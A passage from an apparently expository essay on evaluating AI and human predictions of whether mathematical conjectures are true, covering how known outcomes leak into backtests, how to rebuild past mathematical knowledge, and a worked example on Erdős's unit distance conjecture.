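Only the last three rows come from a random sample, and together they contain 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs. It's tempting to conclude that most new conjectures are false, or that refutations are easier to find. The counts don't settle either question. If all 125 answers are correct, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

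| True conjectures among the 200 | Chance of proving a true one | Chance of refuting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92% | 50% |
| 88 | 63% | 63% |
| 120 | 46% | 88% |

In the first row, most conjectures are false, although false ones are harder to settle than true ones. In the last row, most are true. The share of true conjectures could be anywhere from 28%, if all 75 unresolved ones are false, to 65%, if they are all true.

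Correcting for known problems makes the range wider. If half of the 70 counterexamples exploit careless wording, 35 of those conjectures are still open as intended, and the upper limit rises from 65% to 83%. The proofs are also less impressive than they look, because in nine cases a later preprint had already settled the conjecture, and only three of the models' nine answers included an independent argument. The nine answers are still valid labels if the preprints are right, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to find a proof.

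The order of the results gives some evidence that easy refutations come first. Counterexamples made up 60% of the answers in the first round, 58% in the second and 35% in the third. The Kourovka problems showed a similar trend. If this pattern holds generally, labels from a low-effort first attempt will overstate how often conjectures are false. But the third round produced only 17 answers and used a different model from the first, so the trend could be due to chance or to the change of model.

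### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. If each manuscript settled one conjecture, the release would be one of the largest sets of labels ever published at once. For comparison, the entire Erdős list had 475 yes-or-no answers that month.

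How useful those labels are depends on how many problems the model attempted, and the manuscripts would be the same whether it attempted 800 or 80,000. If it attempted 800 and settled 722, the share of the 800 that are true is known to within about ten percentage points, even if nothing is known about the other 78. If it attempted 80,000, the 722 are less than 1% of them, and the rest could be almost entirely true or almost entirely false.

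Bloom's list can partly make up for a missing total, because he fixed it before the release. According to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the list's 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. That is 25% in about three months, compared with about 6% of all open Erdős problems over the first nine months of the year. These AI successes were not confined to obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten, whatever was true of earlier ones.

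The 17 conjectures include the five that GPT-6 Astra had settled in Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts. The other 12 were among the 63 it had failed to settle, so almost a fifth of those were settled within a few months.

The remaining 51 problems are harder to interpret because Epoch AI lists who solved each problem but not which ones OpenAI's model attempted. The model may have tried and failed to solve some of the 51, which would be a sign that they are difficult, since it solved many of the others. It may never have tried the rest.

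## How does the known outcome leak into a test?

Testing predictions about open conjectures can take decades. Retrodiction, also called backtesting, is faster. The tester picks a settled conjecture and asks what probability the predictor would have given it at an earlier date. For example, a tester might ask a model released in 2027 how likely the three-variable Jacobian conjecture was to be true, given what people knew in June 2026. The result is worthless if the model has learned about the July counterexample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways outcomes reach language models in tests about elections, wars and other events. Most of these leaks have a counterpart in mathematics.

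### Answers in the training data

The outcome leaks most obviously through training text that contains the proof or a news story about it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) use a simple model in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* to show that even a vague trace of the answer is enough to distort a score. Suppose a partly remembered answer moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the value it would otherwise have to the truth. The error is multiplied by $1-w$, so the Brier penalty is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$.

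Suppose a model would give the three-variable Jacobian conjecture 90% without any memory of the outcome. With $w = 0.5$, its forecast drops to 45% and its penalty drops from 0.81 to 0.20, which is three quarters of the gain that full memory would produce. For a true conjecture that the model would also have given 90%, the same memory lowers the penalty only from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising results, which in mathematics also get the most press coverage.

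To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's stories stated the outcomes. Training on one story that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 stories, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the information in the stories.

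Using only conjectures settled after a model's training cutoff should prevent leaks, but developers sometimes add data from after the published cutoff, such as users' ratings of answers. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year, and it gave no date. After they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. It is safer to use only conjectures settled after the model's release. If a model has a stated cutoff of June 2026 but came out in August, the Jacobian conjecture is a poor test of it.

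### Wording that dates from after the answer

Mathematicians often rename a conjecture once someone proves it. The Bieberbach conjecture, for instance, is now also called de Branges's theorem, and a tester who uses that name gives away the answer. (Fermat's Last Theorem is an exception, since it had that name for centuries before anyone proved it.)

The choice of a special case can reveal as much as a name. Before July 2026, most discussions of the Jacobian conjecture concerned either two variables or any number of variables, so a question about exactly three suggests that there is a new result for that case.

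People also add hypotheses. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, describe a library of problems written in Lean, and give Erdős problem 978 as an example of a question that changed. It concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$, and originally asked whether infinitely many of the values $f(n)$ are "$(k-2)$-power-free", meaning that no $(k-2)$th power above 1 divides them. Some polynomials fail for a trivial reason. Consider

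$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.$$

Here $k = 5$, so the question is about cubes. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 120, and therefore of 8, so every value of $f$ is divisible by $2^3$. Attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new version that excludes such polynomials. If a tester uses the new wording with a cutoff date before the change, the predictor benefits from a correction that nobody had made by that date.

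Some questions ask for a value, and a statement written after the value is known may already contain it. *Conjecturing* (2025) found that language models do substantially worse at putting problems into formal language when the statement doesn't supply the answer. If someone proved that the answer to the plane-coloring problem is seven and a tester then asked only whether it is seven, the choice of question would hint at the answer. The tester could avoid this by keeping all three coloring conjectures from Epoch AI's benchmark.

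Labels stored with a problem can also leak the outcome. In the Formal Conjectures library, a yes-or-no question has a placeholder for "True" or "False", and a tag records whether the problem is open. A tester who downloads the file after someone has filled in the placeholder needs to remove both the answer and the tag.

### Search results and definitions from later

Forecasting systems often use a search engine, which the tester restricts to pages from before the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found these restrictions unreliable. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October, because the page's stated date was wrong. The online Kourovka Notebook would cause the same problem, because it was first posted in 2014 but its current text includes the January 2026 refutation of Deaconescu's conjecture.

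A search engine limited to old pages still ranks them using what people know now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A search for Fermat's Last Theorem limited to before 1980 might likewise rank papers on elliptic curves highly. Their connection to the theorem became the basis of the proof, but most mathematicians learned of it only in the mid-1980s.

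Definitions and lemmas can leak in the same way. Grigori Perelman introduced the term "κ-noncollapsed" in the 2002 paper that began his proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A tester who asks about the conjecture as of 2001 but supplies a modern glossary of geometry gives the predictor one of the main ideas of the proof. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, also gains definitions and lemmas over time, and a new theorem there can make an open problem easier, so Firsching and colleagues publish snapshots that fix both the problems and the version of Mathlib.

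### Results that circulated early

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, repaired a serious gap in September 1994 and published the proof in 1995. If a dataset uses the publication date as the date the theorem was settled, a predictor with a cutoff of January 1995 would get credit for forecasting a result that had already been widely reported. Rumors, like those about Navier–Stokes, can reach a predictor even before an announcement.

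Partial results are harder to deal with. Suppose earlier papers found that some quantity equals 2, 6 and 20 in dimensions one, two and three, and a new paper proves that it equals $\binom{2n}{n}$ in dimension $n$. A model could guess the formula from the three known values without understanding anything in the new paper.

Leakage is a real concern for ArXivMath, a test described by Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Benchmarks*. A language model turns the abstracts of recent preprints into questions with a single answer, such as a number or a formula. Jenne and colleagues report that even after the initial filtering, a review of 20 questions found that six (30%) were potentially answerable from prior work that the preprints cited. Because the sample is small, the share among all the questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The review also doesn't show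 how many of the six a model would actually have answered from that prior work.

In the filter that Dekoninck and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the full paper and discards the question if earlier work cited there would let someone infer the answer. After all the filters and a human review, about 30 of roughly 200 candidate questions remain each month. The tested models have no web search, because the answers are online. Jenne and colleagues responded to the 30% figure by rechecking their own collection with a stronger model, which removed 337 of 2,261 conjectures that a weaker model had labeled open.

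A predictor may use any result from before its cutoff, so answering from prior work isn't cheating. But if 30% of the "open" questions in a test already had an answer in the literature, a high score would partly measure how well the predictor knows the literature.

### Questions chosen because their answers are known

A test can leak answers even if the predictor has seen nothing written after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues compare retrodiction to a question from a time traveler. If someone from 2035 who already knows the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure of a no. They found this kind of leak in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in one by Tao and colleagues.

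In mathematics, the way a tester collects labels can have the same effect. If the tester takes only "falsifiable" conjectures, like the 25 on the Erdős list, and only those that computer searches have settled, all of them will be false.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which someone could have confirmed every possible outcome by the time of the test. That works for "Will anyone prove the conjecture by 2030?" but not for "Is the conjecture true?", since a true conjecture may remain unproved indefinitely.

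Fame makes the problem worse. Suppose that 70 of 100 conjectures are true. A skilled predictor gives 90% to 60 of them, of which 54 are true, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are true. It is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that the newspapers report only the six refutations that surprised everyone, which are the six false conjectures that the predictor rated at 90%. Here are the average Brier scores:

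| Test | Always "false" (0%) | Always 50% | Skilled predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 conjectures | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| All 30 false ones | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| The six famous refutations | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| The same six, plus six true ones it rated at 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

On the famous refutations, a predictor that always answers "false" gets a perfect score, and the skilled predictor scores very badly. Adding an equal number of true conjectures, as in the last row, removes the reward for always answering "false". But the skilled predictor still scores worse than one that always says 50%, because the tester chose the false conjectures for being surprising.

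A model can learn from its training data to favor the answer "false" without learning the answer to any test question. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 83% of the outcomes in the invented news stories were "no", and the answers of the model trained on them shifted toward "no" on other questions. A model trained on news of the 2026 refutations might similarly shift toward "false" on conjectures.

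Testers who write questions after the outcome is known can also leave clues to the answer in the style of the questions. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news articles. The same check would be easy to run on conjectures. If a program that only counts words can tell the true conjectures from the false ones, a high score on the test is weak evidence of mathematical judgment.

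### Are open problems free of contamination?

Even a test made of open problems can leak, because some of them may already have been solved in the literature. An earlier version of *Formal Conjectures* called its 1,029 open conjectures a "zero-contamination" benchmark, on the grounds that no training text can contain a proof that doesn't exist. The revised version no longer makes that claim. Of the 100 open problems the team had set aside as a fixed test, it has since reclassified 17 as solved. At least 3 of the 100 had already been settled in the literature when the team set them aside.

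The other 14 show a different limitation. Once someone settles an open problem, the answer can enter the training data of new models, so the problem is a clean test only of forecasts made before it was settled.

The claim is also stronger for finding proofs than for predicting truth. If a problem is open, a model that produces a valid proof can't have copied a complete one. But Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that models may have read informal discussions and partial results, which can be most of what a model needs to predict truth. A model that gives the Riemann hypothesis 92% may be repeating the Metaculus forecast. Paleka and colleagues likewise argue that matching human accuracy on prediction markets is no achievement if a model can look up the human forecast. They suggest measuring how much the model improves on that forecast.

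### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The standard check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly released mathematics competitions and found strong signs that they had been trained on an older one, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

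For forecasts, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can suggest leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, probably because a model legitimately knows more about events soon after its cutoff than about events a year later. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't show how much of a difference is due to leakage, however many questions the test has. Leakage may also be present when a model scores equally well before and after its cutoff.

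A better test is to check for a sudden jump in performance at the model's cutoff, because memorized answers stop abruptly there, whereas legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually. On dated programming problems, Zhang and Stadie found jumps of about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and no significant jumps at other dates. On forecasting questions, they found a jump of 0.078 in Brier score at GPT-5.5's cutoff.

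The GPT-5.5 comparison used about 400 questions that resolved within 90 days of the cutoff. Fewer conjectures than that are usually settled in such a window. If a tester follows 1,000 open conjectures and the hazard rate is 1% a year, about five will be settled in that time. At 8% a year, about 40 will be. A large release like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could provide enough, but it would also suddenly change the mix of conjectures, which could itself cause a jump.

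### Changing the question

Another approach is to rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) does this for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by altering variables, constants and phrasing. If a model solves the original but not an equally hard variation, it probably memorized the original. Conjectures are harder to alter this way, because changing a constant may change whether the statement is true. For example, replacing "three variables" with "two variables" in the Jacobian conjecture turns a refuted statement into an open one.

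Rewording a question also can't expose a model that knows the outcome well, since the model will answer correctly however the question is phrased. Zhang and Stadie average a model's forecasts over several paraphrases and look for an error pattern that partial memory would cause. A model that remembers every answer perfectly makes no errors, so their method can't detect it.

Asking about a conjecture's negation tests for a different problem, which is that language models tend to accept whatever statement they are given. Dekoninck and colleagues took 56 true statements from recent preprints and wrote a plausible false version of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 81.3% of the true statements correctly but only 60.7% of the false ones, and two other models showed the same bias. A tester can partly correct for this by asking for the probabilities of both the conjecture and its negation, which should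 add up to 100%, and averaging the results. If a model gives a conjecture 80% and its negation 60%, the second answer implies 40% for the conjecture, and the average is 60%. Consistent answers don't rule out leakage, because a model that has memorized the outcome will be consistent too.

### Asking for the proof

If a model with a supposed cutoff of June 2026 immediately writes down Alpöge's three polynomials, it has almost certainly seen them, but a model that can't may still have read about the outcome. Knowing that a theorem is true is much easier than proving it. Firsching and colleagues found that models working without tools could prove only 22% to 39% of a fixed set of 100 Lean statements. Half of the statements were solved research problems, and the rest were mostly easier.

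A model's confident proof isn't evidence that it remembers the result unless someone checks the proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove false statements, most models usually claimed to have done so. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, much higher than the others, many of which scored below 20%.

The tester can also ask the model to explain its forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the explanation into separate claims and works out when each became known. If a forecast supposedly made in June 2026 mentions a map of degree seven that sends three points to the same point, the leak is obvious. If the explanation mentions only Wang's theorem and Moh's calculations, the model may have reasoned without using the known outcome, or it may have left out what it remembered.

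## How can the state of mathematical knowledge at an earlier date be rebuilt?

To test a predictor on a conjecture that people have since settled, a tester has to supply what people knew on the cutoff date and nothing later. A file that does this needs at least five things:

- the conjecture as people worded it then;
- the special cases and partial results that someone had proved;
- the numerical evidence, including searches that found nothing;
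- the methods available, including those from other fields;
- the opinions that mathematicians had recorded.

Old papers usually contain a conjecture's statement and the partial results, but failed searches and private opinions often went unrecorded. Choosing which of the methods known at the time to include is also difficult, because almost any part of mathematics could bear on a conjecture, and a tester who picks out the relevant part may be guided by the solution.

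### Published, circulated or findable?

Steven Senger tried to improve the best upper bound for the unit distance problem, mostly between 2015 and 2021, and got stuck. He made the work public in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) on May 27, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that the conjecture was false. In 2025, only Senger and anyone he had told knew where his approach ran into trouble.

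The natural standard for a language model is what was public at the time, since that is what it could have read. A human forecaster may also have heard about unpublished work, so a fairer standard for a human includes whatever had circulated in the field.

Some published results are so obscure that hardly anyone could have found them. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Thomas Bloom's website between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. A tester who compiles a file for January 2024 with today's search tools would find some of those solutions, though a mathematician searching at the time would probably have missed them. The test should exclude any problem whose solution was already public by the file's date. For other evidence, it helps to record both when it became public and when someone first connected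 it to the conjecture.

### Old papers and old versions of problem lists

The introduction to a research paper often collects the partial results, methods and opinions on a problem, all written before a known date. Reviewing journals similarly summarize individual papers. The main weakness of printed sources is delay, since a result may circulate for a year or two before a journal publishes it.

Problem lists supply each conjecture's wording and status, but some go back much further than others. The Kourovka Notebook has printed editions from 1965 onward, Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles from about 2001 onward, Bloom's site dates from 2023, and the Formal Conjectures library dates from May 2025. The current Notebook omits eleven of the 1965 problems, so a tester who wants them needs the original issue.

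An old version of a list shows what its editors believed on that date, which may differ from what the literature contained. It is therefore good evidence of how a conjecture was worded, but weaker evidence of whether it had been settled.

Firsching and colleagues put corrections to Formal Conjectures in the next release and never change a frozen one. This protects the wording from hindsight. For example, the library already contained a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, and contributors proved that statement false.

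Freezing a release also preserves its mistakes. The team audited a frozen set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, and found 14 that did not match the intended claim, including 4 that nobody can prove as written. A tester should show the predictor the original wording, including any mistakes, and check that the label applies to that wording rather than to a corrected version.

### Rolling back a proof library

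A library of machine-checked proofs records which theorems were available at each point, and researchers who train automated provers have used this for more than a decade. *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (2012) puts the theorems of a large formal proof project in chronological order and treats the library as though people had developed it in that order. In *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013), a program tries to prove each of 57,897 theorems after learning only from earlier proofs. *DeepMath* (2016) applies neural networks to the same library, with the same ordering.

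The order matters because a random split into training and test theorems can leak information. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) points out that a test theorem may appear as a step in the proof of a training theorem. The researchers therefore also tested their model on 2,807 theorems added to Lean's library, Mathlib, in the five weeks after the training data was collected. The best model proved 37.1% of them. Lean's simplest proof command, which only checks whether two sides are equal by definition, proved 11.6%, so many of the new theorems were trivial. The researchers attribute the model's weaker performance on the new theorems to definitions it had never seen.

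More recent tests follow the same rule. *miniCTX* (2024) includes only theorems created after a cutoff date. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) uses 69 problems that entered Mathlib more than six months after the cutoff of the model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Using only theorems recently added to Mathlib protects tests of formal proof well, but it protects tests of truth prediction much less. A theorem that entered Mathlib last week may have been in textbooks for a century, so the model may have read an ordinary proof even though no Lean proof existed. Every theorem in the library is also true, so the tester would have to add false statements.

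Rolling back the library can also be technically awkward. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that a statement written for one version of Mathlib may fail to compile in another, or may change meaning when someone revises a definition. The tester has to restore the old version of Lean along with the old library.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier can't have memorized a proof from 1976. In principle, a tester could ask such a model about the four color theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, which were all open in 1930. Several groups have built such models.

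Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Their filter missed some later material. An earlier, smaller version identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books.

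Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. After removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, they measured how probable short descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under the model. Models trained on old text gave lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, whereas the probabilities from a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed little with the date of the event. This is reassuring about the average event, but the test could miss a few specific leaks. Tests of mathematical knowledge should also cover theorems with known dates. For instance, talkie should not recognize Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931.

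Teaching these models to answer questions can reintroduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behavior. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only training answers whose words, apart from basic ones such as "the", came from a source written before 1913.

The larger obstacle is that the models are weak. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%, Luo and colleagues' model scored 27.9%, compared with 51.6% for a smaller modern model. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of its training text, although the old books that supply most of the rest also cover science. Scanning errors also make the text harder to learn from. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on ordinary scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Formulas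 are probably harder to scan than prose. Such a model's prediction about the Poincaré conjecture would be free of hindsight, but there is little reason to expect it to be accurate.

Models with later cutoffs can be trained on cleaner text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. The paper measures the value of hindsight by using models to predict stock returns from news headlines. Models whose training text covered the outcome period gained 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return per standard deviation. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions an earlier series of models by Drinkall and colleagues that used reconstructed versions of Wikipedia, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. These models are also small, with 1.3 billion parameters in DatedGPT's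 case.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of a chronologically consistent model as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable without hindsight. A stronger model might have predicted more from the same text.

For recent conjectures, a simpler option is to keep old models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a reported cutoff of June 2024, and anyone with a copy can still ask it about conjectures settled in 2026. This avoids filtering a century of scanned books, and the model is far more capable than talkie. But the test always lags behind the newest models, whose judgment people most want to know about, because it has to wait for conjectures to be settled after their cutoffs.

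### Telling a current model to forget

The easiest method is to instruct a current model to ignore everything after the cutoff date. Researchers have tested how well this works on facts and news events, but not on mathematics.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on questions whose answers had changed. When prompted with an earlier cutoff, the models switched to the older answer for about 82.5% of facts, such as who was president, and moved toward the older meaning for 70.0% of words whose meaning had changed. But they switched only 19.2% of the time when the answer depended on a later event that the question did not mention. For example, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

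A conjecture raises both kinds of question. If a tester sets the cutoff to 2025 and asks whether anyone has settled the unit distance conjecture, a current model may well answer no. But the tester wants to know how the model weighs the evidence, and knowing the outcome can affect that judgment even if the model doesn't mention it.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can disregard later information when told to. Nine models were told to use only information from before January 1, 2023, and to forecast about 475 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both groups. Instead, their Brier scores were better on the older questions by about 0.07, and the instruction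 removed only 48% of the advantage they had without it. The scores of human forecasters' early predictions differed by only 0.011 between the two groups, so the older questions were not much easier.

The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on political ones, possibly because the models were trained on far more text about elections and wars. If so, the method may work reasonably well for an obscure conjecture about integer sequences and badly for the unit distance conjecture, which was in the news around the world.

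The two studies disagree about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, two reasoning models gave the older answer to between 48% and 72% of the questions about indirect effects, compared with 12% to 20% for two ordinary models. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models kept more of their unfair advantage, with a gap of 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the others. The studies could both be right if a reasoning model can work out what people would have expected in 2018 when the question has two clear options, but its knowledge of the outcome still shifts its probabilities. Reading its reasoning would rarely reveal this shift, since 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no explicit reference to anything after the cutoff.

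The prompt's wording makes some difference. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" leaks less later knowledge than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", so the explicit ban is the better choice for a tester who has to use this method.

### The unit distance conjecture at the end of 2025

Suppose a tester wants to know what probability a good predictor would have given Erdős's unit distance conjecture on December 31, 2025.

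Let $U(n)$ be the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in the plane. Erdős asked in 1946 how large $U(n)$ is, and conjectured that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $U(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

**The bounds.** Erdős's first upper bound comes from the fact that two different circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two unit-distance neighbors in common. If each of the $n$ points has $d$ neighbors, there are about $nd^2/2$ ways to choose a point and two of its neighbors. Each of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs can appear at most twice, so

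$$\frac{nd^2}{2} \le n^2, \qquad d \le \sqrt{2n}, \qquad \frac{nd}{2} \le 0.71\,n^{3/2}.$$

In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent from 3/2 to 4/3, where it still stood in 2025.

The best lower bound came from a square grid. The number 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. The number $1105 = 5 \times 13 \times 17$ is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives 32 neighbors. Multiplying by a new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into 1. With the best choice of distance, the grid has $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ unit distances for some constant $c$. The term $c/\log\log n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the grid is consistent with the conjecture.

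**The numerical evidence.** *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a 2025 computer search by Engel and colleagues as the source of the densest known arrangements. Small cases could not have revealed much, because the conjecture turned out to be wrong by a factor of at least about $n^{0.014}$ for $n$ points, which is a difference of only 7% for 100 points and 21% for a million.

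One reason to believe the conjecture was that nobody had significantly improved on the grid in almost 80 years. OpenAI (2026) also mentions theorems by Matoušek and by Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, who showed that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance. These theorems were weaker evidence than they may seem, because ordinary distance has far more symmetry than a typical way of measuring distance.

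The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives another reason in the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues. If no distance can occur much more than $n$ times among the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs of points, there must be almost $n$ different distances. Guth and Katz later proved this consequence. Confirming a consequence makes a conjecture more likely, but often not by much. A forecaster who gave the unit distance conjecture 80% and its consequence 95% should have raised the 80% only to 80/95, or about 84%, after the proof.

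**The refutation.** OpenAI's model generalized the grid, in a way that the *Remarks* simplify:

1. Treat the points of the grid as complex numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. Replace them with the elements of a larger number system, called a CM field, in which each element has $f$ different pictures in the complex plane.
2. Keep the elements, suitably scaled, whose pictures all lie within a fixed distance of zero, and plot just one picture of each.
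3. Look for elements of absolute value 1. In a CM field, an element with absolute value 1 in one picture has it in all of them, so adding it to another element moves every picture by exactly one unit. Most sums therefore give another pair of plotted points one unit apart, as long as the allowed region is large enough.
4. To get many such elements, choose fields in which a fixed prime number splits into $f$ pairs of factors. The choices from each pair multiply, so their number grows exponentially with $f$.
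5. Use the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, from the 1960s, to show that suitable fields exist for ever larger $f$ without becoming so complicated that the losses cancel the gain.

The number of points $n$ is then at most $A^f$, and the average number of unit-distance neighbors is at least $B^f$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed numbers greater than 1. So

$$B^f = (A^f)^{\log B/\log A} \ge n^{\log B/\log A}.$$

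This is a fixed power of $n$, which the conjecture rules out. In the simplified proof, the exponent is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin chose the fields more carefully in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and raised the exponent to 0.014.

All the main tools for the proof already existed in 2025. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to find special elements of number fields, and Lenstra had used the same kind of fields to construct error-correcting codes. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built sequences of fields in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs.

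Nobody had combined them for this purpose. Sawin explains that the obvious generalization fixes one field and lets the region grow, which gives essentially Erdős's old bound for any choice of field. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying fields with bounded $f$. He considered letting $f$ grow but found the idea daunting, and made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts with the right backgrounds would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying OpenAI's if anyone had asked them to look for one.

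With this history, the tester can sort the evidence:

| Item | Include in a file for December 31, 2025? |
|---|---|
| The bounds from 1946 and 1984 | Yes |
| The introduction to Alon, Bucić and Sauermann's 2025 paper | Yes |
| Erdős's offers of \$300 in 1982 and \$500 in 1995 for a proof or disproof | Yes |
| The Golod–Shafarevich theorem, in a general mathematics library | Yes |
| The same theorem, in a short list of relevant methods | No, it points to the solution |
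| Senger's notes from 2015 to 2021 | Only if private work counts |
| Tsimerman's failed attempt | Only if private work counts and he made it before 2026 |
| The statement that most experts believed the conjecture, written in May 2026 | No, it could reflect hindsight |
| Sawin's exponent | No |

The rows on the Golod–Shafarevich theorem show why methods are hard to reconstruct. One solution is to give the predictor the entire dated literature and let it search. Another is to include only methods cited in earlier papers on the problem, a rule the tester can apply without knowing the answer. In this case the rule would probably leave out the method that worked, which the mathematicians also overlooked.

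Even a vague hint can reveal whether a conjecture is true. Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it, and suggests "look for a counterexample" as the first hint here. For someone who thought the conjecture had a 10% chance of being false, this hint would carry $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A person trying to settle the conjecture would still have to find the counterexample, but the hint already reveals that the conjecture is false, which is all a truth predictor has to determine.

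A good forecaster would also want to know who tried to prove the conjecture and who tried to disprove it, but the file would lack this because nobody kept a record. Bloom thinks that most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture, which would make eighty years without a counterexample weaker evidence that it is true. OpenAI's model did leave a record, and Arul Shankar notes that most of its reasoning went into trying to construct a counterexample. That might reflect a low estimate of the conjecture's chance of being true, but Shankar also mentions a general preference for constructions, and the model's output did not include a probability.

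### Many labels now or a few clean ones later

Retrodiction can use every conjecture ever settled, including some that were open for centuries. Waiting for open conjectures to be settled yields a few labels a year, mostly for those settled soon after the prediction. But leakage of the size that Li and colleagues measured would cancel much of the benefit of having more labels.

In the earlier example, the calibrated predictor that answered either 95% or 45% had an average Brier score only 0.06 better than the one that always answered 70%. Leakage improved the models' scores on Metaculus questions by slightly more than that, 0.07. A model with no skill could therefore appear better than a skilled predictor that doesn't know the outcomes.

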